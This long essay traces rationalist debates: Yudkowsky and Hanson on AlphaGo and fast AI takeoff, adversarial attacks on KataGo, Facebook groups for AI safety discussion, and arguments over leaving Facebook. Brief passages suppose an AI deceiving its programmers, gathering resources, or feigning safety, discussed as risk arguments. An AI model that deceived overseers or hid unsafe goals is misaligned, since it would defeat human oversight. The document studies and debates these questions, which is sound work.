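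In the addendum, Yudkowsky described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs". He admitted that MIRI had given little thought to such systems, partly because it had concentrated on AI that rapidly improves itself. A commenter on Hanson's blog thought the phrase avoided the obvious conclusion that AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, but not a lot. The 4–1 score fits either description. In May 2017 a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by three games to none. This supports Yudkowsky's view of where Go programs were heading, but doesn't show how good the 2016 version was.

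### Hanson's reply

Hanson disagreed with a different part of the essay. His 2008 debate with Yudkowsky had been about "foom", their term for a very fast rise in an AI system's abilities, particularly through self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought this could happen within a single project that left everyone else behind. Hanson expected many firms to contribute, sharing tools and trading components.

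Yudkowsky wrote that everything about AlphaGo fitted the local picture. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs and had used very little of the detailed tuning in the best open-source ones. It had built on a method similar to the one behind its earlier Atari-playing system, which learned dozens of video games without adjustments for each, and had jumped past all its competitors. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 he had pointed out that AI companies did not trade components, and Hanson had answered that they would once AI improved. He wrote that they still did not, even though AI had improved.

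After the two men argued about this on Facebook, Hanson summarised his position on Overcoming Bias in *How Different AGI Software*. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product. But he argued that most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the broader the thing being improved, the less any single advance matters. A firm may leap ahead with one good idea, while a nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of many firms. An AI able to do nearly all the mental work in an economy would need a range of skills more like a nation's than a firm's. AlphaGo had one skill, so even a big jump in Go was not obviously unusual for software.

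Hanson saw the main disagreement as whether the software behind general AI will differ from other software in a way that lets a small team make an unusually broad advance and keep its lead. He asked people who believed this to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that some kinds of AI progress were lumpier and more general than the rest. He thought a local foom was possible but had received more attention than its importance justified.

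This is a good answer to treating AlphaGo as evidence about general AI. It is less effective against the suspicion that general AI might itself come from a simple method, because the comparison with a nation assumes that broad competence must be built from many separate skills. The Atari system was a small counterexample, since one design had learned dozens of skills, though only for playing video games.

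Commenters on Hanson's post offered evidence for both sides. One cited a paper on the program that had recently beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The paper broke down a year's improvement of about 400 rating points. A couple of changes had contributed about 80 points each, a few had contributed 25 to 35, and many had contributed less, much as Hanson would expect. Another commenter gave Google's early lead in search as an example of one firm getting well ahead, but noted that the gap had since narrowed. Someone else questioned whether economic output was the right measure, because an agent might be able to seize power without being able to manufacture anything. A sceptic doubted that a trained network could improve itself at all, because he imagined it could no more explain how it worked than a person could explain their own brain.

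Some LessWrong readers drew a lesson nearly opposite to Yudkowsky's. In the discussion *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, one participant concluded that AI research was more incremental and predictable than the community had thought, and that a sudden breakthrough in someone's garage was probably not the main danger. Another asked whether MIRI should change course, since Yudkowsky had apparently been wrong to bet against neural networks.

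### What later Go programs showed

Yudkowsky relayed in the essay Hassabis's suggestion that DeepMind might next train a Go program without human games. DeepMind published the result, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017. It used one neural network where AlphaGo had used two, started from the rules alone, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. *Progress in AI seems to be accelerating*, a mailing-list post from that month, reported that AlphaGo Zero had beaten the older program 100 games to none, using 4 specialised processors where the older one had needed 48.

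Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as further evidence against Hanson. On his reading, Hanson thought accumulated human knowledge would hold back sudden gains in AI. Go players had accumulated knowledge for centuries, and DeepMind discarded all of it and got a better program. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed game in which a program can generate its own practice. He replied that people also had everything they needed to learn the game, and took centuries to do it. If the prediction of slow progress in AI now depended on the real world being much harder to learn from than Go, he wanted Hanson's side to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

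The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Self-play gives a program millions of games, each with a definite result, and few real tasks offer anything similar. Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He took this to mean that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own view had been.

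Observers disagree about how far AlphaGo departed from the trend. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that the result looked at least slightly less sudden after accounting for the resources behind it. Years later, Yudkowsky recalled expert forecasters giving AlphaGo only a 20 percent chance of beating Lee. A LessWrong reader replied that Good Judgment Open had put the chance at 65 percent the day before the match, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have had another source in mind.

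DeepMind's lead in Go did not last. DeepMind published its methods, and in 2018 Facebook's AI researchers released a superhuman program based on them. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu began largely on his own, soon became one of the strongest programs anyone could download. Hanson had said that a local foom would require a team to keep its advantage for an important length of time. In Go, a single company made the jump, as Yudkowsky stressed, but others caught up within a year or so. DeepMind had little reason to keep its Go methods secret, so its openness may not predict what a company would do with something more valuable.

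KataGo also gave researchers a way to test the claim about instrumental efficiency. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Amateurs could defeat this program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

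A person who knows about the ring can therefore watch a superhuman Go program and correctly say that it is making a mistake, which Yudkowsky had treated as almost impossible. His definition still holds, since he had written that anyone who could predict such errors would have found an inefficiency. His guess about a wide Kasparov Window also holds, as does his advice in ordinary positions, where a spectator who disagrees with KataGo will nearly always be wrong. But no one had noticed the weakness in years of ordinary play, so a long record of looking efficient was poor evidence that a program had no exploitable flaws.

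The flaw was also hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, by KataGo's developers, added positions from the attack to its training. The second trained attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and the third used a different kind of neural network. Newly trained attackers won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games against the respective defences, mostly with variations on the ring. The defenders did better against attacks they had already met, but an opponent might not repeat those.

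### The repost, the comments and Arbital

The Future of Life Institute published its copy on the day of the fifth game, crediting Yudkowsky and noting that the piece first appeared on his Facebook page. The copy includes both the note about the fourth game and the addendum, which show that he changed his mind during the match. It doesn't include his replies to people who challenged him on Facebook. Hanson's post confirms that the two men had a discussion there, but it gives Hanson's conclusions without quoting Yudkowsky's replies, so it doesn't show whether either man conceded anything.

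Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate is much better preserved. The e-book includes their own comments after each chapter, with a link to the original post, and LessWrong users were still returning to it many years later. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a LessWrong post that scored both men's predictions, used the book as its only text because choosing one document in advance makes it harder to pick out flattering or embarrassing quotations. Nobody could do the same for the 2016 argument with only Hanson's summary of it. Hanson's general reasons for doubting a sudden takeoff are easier to find because he also gave them in an interview with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which published its notes as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016).

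The essay's vocabulary came partly from Arbital, a website meant to succeed Wikipedia, which Yudkowsky had proposed in about 2014. He wrote its page on cognitive uncontainability in July 2015, eight months before the match. The essay uses the term as an established name but never mentions Arbital, so readers could not learn from the text alone that a fuller definition existed.

Arbital was on the open web, but it nearly disappeared after the project ended in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes a site where nobody could register or log in and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team and MIRI eventually moved the public pages to LessWrong, and a separate archive also keeps a copy of the page on cognitive uncontainability. Because the definitions were published outside Facebook, people who had not been present when they were written could still rescue them.

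### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

Later that month, Yudkowsky had a similar public argument with the economist Bryan Caplan on EconLog, an economics blog. Yudkowsky had asked which of four statements about AI Caplan denied, and Caplan quoted all four and answered each.

Caplan accepted the first two statements, that AI systems are not automatically nice and that one might harm people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. He rejected the third, that AI might gain in ability very quickly or end up far more capable than people. He thought Hanson had won the foom debate, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. He also objected that Yudkowsky had claimed only a "possibility", when almost anything is possible, and asked for a probability with a date. To the fourth statement, that these points together made unfriendly AI a critical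 problem, he replied that people aren't automatically nice either. He thought it plausible that some AI would be dangerous, but mainly because governments would make it so on purpose, and this frightened him no more than the unpleasant governments that already existed.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on 30 March. He agreed that only probabilities mattered, but said that nobody had good knowledge of when advanced AI would arrive. Judging by his own plans, he seemed to be working with a horizon of 8 to 40 years. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass for human in an unrestricted hour-long conversation and life was still normal two years later. He then asked Caplan why he was not worried about dangerous AI, and suggested three possible reasons: that a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would never get much smarter than people,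 or that only a government would build anything so unpleasant.

Within about an hour, another commenter pointed out a problem with Caplan's position. Caplan had agreed that a system with an innocent goal might still have reasons to gather resources and deceive its programmers, so people could build a dangerous AI by accident, without a malevolent government. This seems right, and it leaves Caplan depending almost entirely on his view that AI would not gain abilities quickly. A software developer in the same thread added that every large program has bugs, and that he had always been able to fix the ones he met by restoring from a backup, but that the world has no backup to restore.

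Many of the other comments were worse. One multiplied four guesses of 50 percent to get a 6 percent chance of disaster, and another digressed into taxes and drug laws. Yudkowsky could have blocked these commenters on his own page, but not on EconLog. The site took down one comment whose author had not confirmed an email address, but the rest are still there, with names and times, directly below the statements under debate.

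## Facebook groups for rationalists and for AI safety

Someone with few Facebook friends could still reach a large audience by posting in a group. Rationalists and effective altruists had their own groups, some for a whole movement and others for a city, a profession or a subject such as AI safety. Most of the evidence about these groups comes from directories, announcements and comments on other sites rather than from the groups' own posts.

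The table lists seven groups that have some public record. A dash marks a detail missing from the descriptions. The founders of the philosophy and editing groups wrote about them on the Effective Altruism Forum, but the descriptions of the other five don't include their founders' names.

| Group | Started | Members | Intended for | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | By 2015 | — | — | — |
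| Effective Altruists (the main group) | November 2012 | Apparently over 5,000 by 2020 | Anyone interested in effective altruism | Active, March 2026 |
| AI Safety Discussion (Open) | — | — | Anyone, including beginners | Semi-active, March 2026 |
| AI Safety Discussion (private) | — | — | People who know AI or AI safety | Semi-active, March 2026 |
| Philosophy group | — | About 120 when announced | Rationalists and effective altruists | — |
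| Effective Altruism Editing and Review | About 2015 | 9 | Experienced writers and reviewers | — |
| Bountied Rationality | By November 2020 | — | People offering or seeking paid tasks | — |

### Reasons for starting a group

The philosophy group's founder acknowledged that people could already write about philosophy on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. But they were reluctant to post there without putting in a huge amount of effort, and the founder wanted somewhere easier to post. Posts did not have to relate to rationality or altruism. A member could put a half-formed question to about 120 people with similar interests, and nobody could vote it down.

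The group Effective Altruism Editing and Review let writers get criticism before they published. A writer could ask whether any of the nine members knew about a subject such as global health, and share the draft only with those who volunteered. The founder did not consider this secretive, reasoning that an unpublished draft belonged to its author.

In the Bountied Rationality group, people offer money for help with tasks. LessWrong's *Bounties (active)* links to the group, and the edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Bounties (closed)* (2020) includes a similar link from 1 November 2020, so the group existed by then. Some of the tasks concern AI risk. One came from Palisade Research, which produces demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities, and a user called bwr copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum. Palisade had listed 21 of its beliefs about AI, including that a strategic AI system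 would try to look safe whether or not it was. It offered at least $20 each for the best evidence for and against each belief, plus 4 to 20 bonuses of $50, for a total of between $1,040 and $1,840. The copy has no comments and doesn't include any submissions made on Facebook.

Local groups helped people who couldn't meet in person. The Buffalo entry in LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong meetups (deprecated)*, last updated in July 2017, invites readers to share thoughts and ask questions in the Facebook group even if they can't attend meetups. *Sharing Our Archived Workplace & Professionals Groups Overview* lists Facebook groups for effective altruists in biology, biosecurity, academia, marketing and education.

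Specialised groups could also be set up outside Facebook. In May 2014, *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* introduced a Google Group for technical discussion of "friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits people. The post explained that LessWrong wasn't enough because it had little such discussion at the time, technical posts could get lost there, and some potential contributors didn't read the site. A reader mentioned an existing Google Group on decision theory with a similar scope, which the founder had never heard of. People outside a Facebook group could overlook it just as easily, but its posts could appear in a feed that its members were already reading.

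### Getting in

The main effective altruism group was the easiest to find. Anthis, who helped moderate it for several years, recalls in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) that online discussion had largely converged on it by about 2014. Even so, a newcomer complained in *September open thread* (2015) that they had found a Reddit page, the Effective Altruism Forum and two Facebook groups, among other places, but no well-organised central forum.

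Members could add their Facebook friends to the main group without asking, so some people did not have to look for it. In *May open thread*, from the same year, a member reported having just added about 40 people this way, roughly a tenth of their Facebook friends. One reader said this would be pretty annoying, though mostly Facebook's fault for allowing it. Another said they would have been slightly annoyed at most and would have left the group. A third realised that about 3 percent of their own friends might be receptive and immediately invited them.

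Facebook's software also favours people with contacts, because it may suggest groups that a user's friends have joined, according to Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system*. Meta is describing the current system, which may differ from the one used in 2015.

Strangers could ask to join a closed group, and its administrators could ask them questions before admitting them. Ovadya's *Facebook Group Challenges* describes this process in a rapidly growing group, which it does not identify as rationalist. People invited by members apparently didn't have to answer the questions. The answers also seemed to disappear once someone had filled them in, so moderators couldn't consult them later.

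Outsiders could not find secret Facebook groups or ask to join them. The founder of Effective Altruism Editing and Review kept the group closed but refused to make it secret, so that outsiders could find it and request to join. On LessWrong, a commenter who wanted a more advanced effective altruism group asked somebody to create one or, jokingly, to add them if a secret society already had one. The commenter had no way to check whether such a group existed. Another participant doubted that Facebook suited productive discussion even among more committed people.

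Some groups also had membership conditions unrelated to reading. When a participant in *May open thread* asked whether effective altruists should study how evangelical religions recruit people, a reply pointed to Christians and EA, a group only Christians could join, and suggested that someone could join, ask there and report back. Every group also required a Facebook account. One person opened an account in about 2016 only because so much of the effective altruists' communication seemed to happen on Facebook, and found this somewhat annoying.

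### Open and private discussion of AI safety

The two AI safety groups had nearly the same name and subject. EA Forum's *AI Safety Discussion* describes the open group as a place to discuss advances in AI and how to keep it "robust and beneficial to humanity", and links to the private one. Linsefors's directory *Lots of links*, last updated in December 2024, describes the private group as primarily for people who have experience in AI or machine learning or are familiar with AI safety, and encourages beginners to join the open group.

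According to this description, the private group chose members for their knowledge rather than their personal connections. A student who had read the Sequences and some technical papers, but knew nobody in the field, could reasonably have applied. But it is unclear from the description how anyone checked an applicant's knowledge, and familiarity with the subject would have been harder for a student to demonstrate than a job in machine learning.

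The directories don't explain why there were two groups either. The most obvious reason is that experienced members of a growing group get tired of correcting beginners. Effective altruists were already arguing about this in December 2013, when Ben Kuhn wrote that newcomers who had not absorbed the standards of discussion were flooding the main Facebook group. He warned that if this continued, the community would have nowhere left to work out together what was true. Jeff Kaufman agreed in *Quality of EA Discussion* (2013) that good places for discussion were valuable, but he was not sure the group was getting worse.

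Members were still arguing about the main effective altruism group six years later. JanBrauner (2020), in *How do you feel about the main EA facebook group?*, wrote that ignorance and aggression made the group as unpleasant to read as YouTube comments, and favoured stronger moderation. Someone else thought its tone was much better than that of most Facebook groups with more than 5,000 people. This person said that moderators stepped in when members insulted each other and that questions usually got reasonable answers, but found the discussion much worse than in smaller effective altruism groups on Facebook. Both gave personal impressions, and neither compared particular threads.

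If the defender was right about smaller groups, people in the private AI safety group probably had better conversations. They could rely on shared knowledge instead of explaining each time why programmers might be unable to switch off a dangerous system. An administrator could also remove people who lowered the standard of discussion, as Yudkowsky occasionally did in the LessWrong group, but excluding beginners in advance took less work and caused fewer quarrels.

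The private group put beginners at a disadvantage because they could not read the experts' explanations. A question that a researcher had answered well there one week might get a poor answer in the open group the next. Another participant in the 2020 discussion thought that heavier moderation would not help the main group, because most of the bad material was in the comments, which are hard to moderate. This person wanted people who had thought carefully about effective altruism to spend more time in the group and improve the discussion, but admitted to having done the opposite. A private group gives such people a reason to leave the open one. Researchers could belong to both, but the directories don't show how many did.

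Closing a group also affects how a movement looks to outsiders. During a later discussion of the main effective altruism group, someone worried that stricter moderation would add to a widespread view of the movement as exclusive and elitist. They accepted that poor discussion might put off promising newcomers, but hoped that most people expected little of Facebook and would judge the movement by the better articles that members linked to.

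Both AI safety groups still exist. *Communities*, a directory last updated on 30 March 2026, rates them "semi-active", along with a Facebook group on careers in AI safety. The online communities it rates "very active" are mostly on other platforms, especially the chat service Discord. The person who ran another Facebook group, Buddhists in EA, moved it to a mailing list after giving up Facebook, and explained in *Relaunching Buddhists in EA* that moderating the old group had mostly meant dealing with spam.

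### Real names

Facebook expected people to use their real names, and one rationalist thought this made critics more accountable. In 2017, a LessWrong user with a string of digits for a name attacked the Berkeley rationalist community, made accusations against people in it, and wrote that the world would be better off if the post's author and anyone like him killed themselves. Another participant replied that they had also criticised Bay Area rationalists, but on Facebook, under their real identity and with a record of past behaviour that people could judge. More than a thousand people could see those posts, and the participant would have to face the consequences of getting something wrong, unlike the anonymous critic.

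The participant acknowledged that mistakes did less damage in closed groups and chats. They suggested that the critic could have raised the accusations in private channels or asked a friend to do it.

Another person wanted LessWrong to leave the attack up. They found it useful to know that someone who seemed to have had contact with the Berkeley community believed such things, or was at least angry enough to write as if they did. They also thought people had become far too sensitive about tone, and that this limited what others could learn.

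A real name would probably have discouraged the abuse. It might also have discouraged the accusations, including any that were true, because a critic who lives or works with the people concerned has a lot to lose. The participant who praised real names had little to lose because they did not live in the Bay Area or plan to move there. A record of past behaviour only helps readers who can find it, and posts on Facebook were hard to find even when they were public.

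### Counting what outsiders could not see

In August 2018, a member of the main effective altruism group wanted to compile its most popular posts but gathered that Facebook gave even administrators no way to do this. The member therefore used a program to extract the text of the group's pages and published *EA Facebook Group Greatest Hits*, a list of the 50 posts with the most likes and other reactions. In one, from 2015, Robert Wiblin estimated from another page's statistics that each extra like put a post into 100 to 200 more people's feeds. In another, a lawyer asked whether a bumper sticker about charity might stop clients from seeing a cheap car as a sign of failure.

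The list shows what members liked but leaves out the comments, including all the arguments beneath the posts. The member had trouble counting the comments correctly. Anthis writes that much of the movement's early discussion on social media and by email is lost, although Facebook's search still finds some old posts in the group.

*How much research shared on Facebook happens outside of public pages* (Enkhbayar, Haustein and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much a search of public pages would miss across Facebook as a whole. It used two sources of data on shares of 61,848 articles that the scientific journal PLOS ONE published from 2015 to 2017. One was Altmetric, a company that searches a chosen list of public Facebook pages and groups for mentions of research. The other was Facebook's API, the interface that lets other programs read its data. The researchers looked up as many as ten web addresses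 for each article, and Facebook returned the number of times users had shared each address anywhere on the site, including in closed groups.

Together, the two methods found 23,322 articles shared on Facebook. Both methods found 7,716 of them, Altmetric alone found 1,907, and the API alone found 13,699, or 58.7 percent. The researchers inferred that people had shared these 13,699 articles only outside public pages and groups.

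The 58.7 percent figure is a share of articles, not posts. If one public page mentioned an article once and people shared it 200 times in closed groups, both methods would find the article, and it would not be part of the 58.7 percent. Enkhbayar and colleagues conclude that more than half of all Facebook engagement takes place between users, but a count of articles can't establish that.

An article's absence from Altmetric's data also does not prove that nobody shared it publicly. The researchers did not know which pages were on Altmetric's list, and the API returned only totals, so they could not look at the posts. The list covered pages and groups, not personal profiles. If Yudkowsky had shared a PLOS ONE article on his profile in a post as public as his AlphaGo essay, it would probably have counted as private unless a listed page had also mentioned it.

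The percentage is therefore a poor guide to rationalist discussion, even though the articles date from the right years. Half of the articles were in clinical medicine. The share that people had posted in public also varied by field. It was 55.1 percent in earth and space science, 35.1 percent in mathematics and 24.8 percent in engineering and technology. Much of what rationalists posted was their own writing, but both methods looked for references to published articles. Neither would have counted an argument about AI risk that someone posted in a closed group without linking to anything.

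## The dispute over leaving Facebook, 2017 and after

Facebook decided what appeared in each member's feed, so even someone who belonged to all the right groups could miss a post. In April 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York blogger well known in the rationalist community, gave this as one of his main reasons for telling people to leave. He detailed his complaints in a post, "Against Facebook", and followed it with a comparison of the alternatives and a call to action. He and his critics argued mostly on blogs, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so their arguments are still on the open web. Some members of the community also paid for a tool that would let people leave together. There is less evidence about it, mostly comments by people discussing why it had failed.

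### What Mowshowitz wanted instead

Mowshowitz began from seven things that a good system of communication should do:

1. People should have few places to check, and checking should cost them little.
2. They should know which messages others expect them to have seen.
3. They should be able to see everything they want, know that they have seen it, and wade through little else on the way.
4. Putting something off until later should not mean losing it.
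5. They should stay in control, and avoid services that are "out to get you", his phrase for products built to take as much from their users as they can.
6. Anything of lasting use should go where the world can find it, refer to it and build on it.
7. Writers should be able to reach the people they want to reach.

The second requirement came partly from experience. Friends assumed that Mowshowitz had seen anything important on Facebook, sometimes even after he had told them repeatedly that he never looked at it. Suppose an organiser announces there that a meetup has moved, and the post appears in the feeds of 25 of the 40 people who planned to come. The other 15 go to the wrong address. The organiser thinks they weren't paying attention, but they had no way of knowing about the post. Mowshowitz wanted everyone to assume that a person had not seen a Facebook post unless that person said so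 or responded to it.

He preferred email for such messages because it settles who is at fault when one is missed. The sender is at fault if the message never arrives, and the recipient is at fault if it reaches their inbox and they haven't read it after a reasonable time. He recommended email lists for making plans among friends even when the event already had a Facebook page.

Email could not serve as an archive, so he wanted anything public that would still be valuable in a week to go on a blog, or on a community site such as LessWrong if it was long and fitted there. Readers would follow the blogs with an RSS reader, a program that collects new posts from many sites and tracks which ones the user has read. Someone who went away for two weeks could come back to a list of 30 unread posts and work through it. On Facebook, the software would have rearranged the feed in the meantime, and the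 only way to be confident of catching up with someone was See First, a setting that put chosen accounts at the top.

Mowshowitz considered Twitter optional but liked it for short remarks and for getting the attention of prominent strangers, who often replied. He described its timeline as strictly chronological, so readers could scroll down and resume where they had stopped, and he thought anything worse than this was really bad. But Twitter had begun ranking part of the timeline in 2016, although users could switch most of that off. He was wary of chat services such as Slack and Discord because each one was another place to check.

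He said people could keep their accounts and use Facebook for events, contact details and Messenger. They could also check groups, but only as much as their social lives required, and post links to things they had written elsewhere, though they should feel bad about it. These exceptions follow from the seventh requirement. He acknowledged that many who knew better still used Facebook because it let them reach people, and that reaching people might require some compromise.

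### Talk that people don't want anyone to find

Within days, the blogger who found the word "publish" scary replied with *On Social Spaces* (2017). The blogger agreed with Mowshowitz that Facebook's incentives differed from its users', that its feed consumed their time, and that extended thoughts belonged on blogs. But the blogger thought he had left out a need that blogs and Twitter could not meet, and predicted that anyone who took his advice would soon drift back to the usual mixture of Facebook, Tumblr and blog posts.

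The blogger wanted some conversations to disappear, and wrote that for these "not having a search function is a feature". Search engines usually index tweets, and anyone can read a person's old tweets on Twitter. The blogger did not want every online space to be open to a "weird conservative uncle" within ten minutes, or to people digging up personal details ten years later. Twitter users could limit their tweets to approved followers but, as far as the blogger knew, could not show different tweets to different followers. Facebook users could show posts to only some of their friends by using friend lists and groups.

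The blogger valued Facebook's failure to preserve things, which contradicts Mowshowitz's sixth requirement. Mowshowitz had described that failure as a plain defect. The blogger added that many people find it hard to speak when too many others are watching. The blogger compared a good Facebook thread to a conversation at a party, credited such threads with improving several important friendships, and said that they might be the only place where someone who doesn't feel safe elsewhere can speak at all.

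Facebook also helped with ideas that were not ready for a blog. The blogger argued that many thoughts worth sharing can't get over the barrier of becoming a post, but that some eventually would if they had a safe place to grow first. *On Social Spaces* itself started as a Facebook comment, and the blogger doubted that it would have existed otherwise. It is also an example of what Mowshowitz was asking for, because the comment became a blog post that people can still read. No one knows how many other comments of similar quality went no further, and a community that relies on Facebook for its first drafts will lose the ones that nobody rewrites.

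Mowshowitz replied graciously under the post. He accepted that Facebook was good for easy, casual, private communication and that nobody had built what he called "Goodbook", a site that did these things without the harm, so some people might have to "compromise with sin". But he didn't believe the privacy was real. He thought that posting to hundreds or thousands of people was basically publishing, even if there was a norm against passing things on. He would put nothing on Facebook that he would mind seeing in a public forum, except in small secret groups, and he regarded even those as no safer than email, which tends to leak when its author would least like it to.

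The blogger replied by describing two habits that made Facebook somewhat more private. One was commenting only on posts that friends had limited to their own friends, and the other was showing posts mostly to a chosen list of people. The blogger was worried about being read by family members, former teachers and people from school, and not much about strangers.

If a friend with 500 contacts writes a friends-only post and the blogger comments on it, all 500 can read the comment, though perhaps only 60 of them know the blogger. Mowshowitz would therefore call the comment public. But the uncle can't read it unless he is one of the 60, and he won't find it in a search. Facebook's settings kept out curious relatives fairly well but did very little to stop a reader from taking a screenshot. Mowshowitz and the blogger were worried about different readers, and each was right about the readers they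 had in mind. The blogger eventually conceded that Facebook "is not as private as it wants you to think it is".

Neither of them discussed strangers such as a student new to the subject, whom friends-only threads shut out as thoroughly as the uncle.

### Three attempts to move people

The blogger had also tried to move people between services, and drew on three cases. In the first, the blogger campaigned to get the rationalists on Tumblr to switch to Diaspora, an open-source social network that runs on many independent servers. A fair number signed up, and some posted, but they soon went back to Tumblr because Diaspora was buggy, lacked features they were used to, and made it hard to find anyone. By the time the blogger wrote about this, the server that held the blogger's account had shut down, and anything people had posted through it was presumably harder to find than posts on Facebook.

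The second case was Signal, an encrypted messaging app that members of the community had recently tried to move everyone to. Somebody set up a chat for a party, and 20 or 30 people joined. Whenever one of them changed devices, all the others got a notice asking them to verify that person's security number. For a while each message appeared four or more times. People who tried to leave the chat on Apple devices kept getting notifications until they deleted the app. Mowshowitz, who had joined Signal but rarely used it, guessed that it was worth keeping for occasions when secrecy mattered.

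Telegram, another messaging app, succeeded. The blogger's partner tried it for the custom stickers, then persuaded the blogger, who persuaded several friends, until most of their circle had moved. They stayed because the app was fast and worked well on poor connections.

The blogger concluded that people overestimate how hard it is to get a crowd to switch and underestimate how good the new service must be to keep it. The crowd's patience is also limited, and everyone who proposes a new app uses up some of it. These conclusions fit the three cases, but it is doubtful how far the cases apply to Facebook. Close friends can move to Telegram one at a time, since two people are enough for a conversation and nobody has to give up their old app, but a writer who leaves Facebook loses hundreds of readers at once. Even in the Diaspora case, people may have returned to Tumblr because Diaspora was bad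 or because too few of the people they wanted to read had come with them. The blogger's account supports both explanations.

### A tool for leaving together

If the second explanation is right, a conditional promise could help everyone leave at the same time. LessWrong's *Assurance Contracts* gives the general form as "I commit to X if Y other people do the same", and uses a protest as its example. If too few people sign, the promise doesn't take effect, so nobody has to march alone.

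Suppose 100 people discuss AI risk on Facebook, and each tells a website how many of them, counting themselves, would have to leave before they would leave too. Ten people say 20, thirty say 40, thirty-five say 60, and the other twenty-five would stay regardless. Without the website nobody leaves, because nobody is willing to go first and nobody knows how many others would go with them. The website looks for the largest group that could leave together with every member's condition met. The first three groups contain 75 people, none of whom asked for more than 60, so all 75 can leave.

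The result depends heavily on who signs up. If all 75 people register, they all leave. But suppose that 16 of the people who said 60 never hear about the website, and one of those who said 40 forgets to fill in the form. That leaves 58 willing people registered, too few for a departure of 60. Only 39 of them would accept a departure of 40, one too few, and the ten who asked for 20 are too few to go by themselves, so nobody leaves.

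Such a website produces common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows the others are willing and knows that the others know it too. In 2015, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, recommended a book on this subject, Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual*, to his online book club, and Chwe discussed it in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* (Farrell, 2015). The LessWrong thread about the rationalists' own tool had "common knowledge machine" in its title.

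According to one reader's summary of the post that opened the thread, a group of people had put real money into a simple tool for getting out of situations like the community's dependence on Facebook. The developers finished a basic version, but the money covered only that, so nobody polished or marketed it. Another participant described it as a tool that let people agree to leave Facebook if and only if enough others left at the same time, and took the poster to be asking why this hadn't worked. Neither participant said how much the tool cost, how many people signed up, or how many it required. According to the summary, poor planning was to blame, and the community's willingness to accept the outcome implied something seriously wrong with the people in it.

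That is a harsh conclusion to draw from one unpolished website. The seventeen missing forms show that marketing was important, but the tool had other problems that money might not have solved. In a separate LessWrong discussion about sites of this kind, one participant pointed out that a count of signatures doesn't distinguish between people, and that they wanted their friends to quit Facebook rather than a million arbitrary strangers. In the example, a woman who asked for 60 may be thinking of a dozen people whose comments she values. If nine of those are among the twenty-five who will never leave, the website has met her condition and made her worse off.

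The same participant wanted a way to hold people to their promises, such as having everyone who pledged to attend a protest deposit $100 and get it back when an organiser scanned a code on their phone. This would work for a protest, which happens once and in one place, but leaving Facebook has to continue every day, and no organiser can check whether somebody has logged back in to look at a group.

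Other sites for conditional promises existed outside the community. PledgeBank had closed in 2015, leaving an archive of its pledges. CollAction was still running, but a participant who looked around it found perhaps six projects, many of which he or she thought resembled advertising, and no way to filter them by language. Someone in the discussion suggested that such a site would need a couple of famous successes before people thought of using it. Someone who later proposed a new service on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for charitable projects, thought simple conditional promises had not caught on partly because no existing service had a good enough interface. The new one would at least have to not look like a phishing scam by the standards of 2023. Its first version would take no deposits and would just remind everybody at the same moment. According to LessWrong, the site's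 users also generally agree that the existing tools are not good enough yet.

### Good enough or stuck

The thread about the tool turned into an argument over whether people were on Facebook because they wanted to be. One participant thought Facebook was "empirically good enough", since people would otherwise have used one of the hundreds of other tools available. People do leave even entrenched services, the participant argued, when something sufficiently better comes along. Each alternative also had drawbacks. The participant disliked Discord because users were expected to treat it like a chat, with all the interruptions that involves, whereas Facebook could be left until later, like email.

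A critic began with events, which even Mowshowitz had exempted. The page for a regular meetup did not show whether it was for the latest meetup or an old one. Search returned events in no evident order, and Facebook limited how many people an organiser could invite, so some people never heard about them. Long posts were also hard to format and to find again, and their comments were hard to sort. The critic saw this as an inadequate equilibrium, a term from Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* for a bad situation that persists because no one person gains by changing their own behaviour. For example, scientists keep using statistical methods that produce unreliable results because journals and colleagues expect them, and the survival of those methods does not show that they are good enough.

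Achmiz argued that if "good enough" means only that people haven't left, then calling Facebook good enough just repeats that they haven't left, and doesn't show how well the site serves their purposes. He also denied that people were choosing Facebook each day, because continuing to use it takes no thought or effort, while leaving means learning what else exists and how to use it. The other participant answered that nobody was making anyone use Facebook, and announced a new policy of replying to Achmiz only once in any thread because of his tone.

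Achmiz was right that continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction. But as a third participant noticed, the critic's diagnosis that people were stuck also requires another service that would leave them all better off if they moved to it together. The third participant doubted that one existed. Facebook spent huge sums on development, and its faults came from how it made money, so a replacement would need another source of income or users who were content with something cruder. The open-source alternatives this participant had tried were bad. Google+ might have been better, but Google would probably have ended up behaving the same way.

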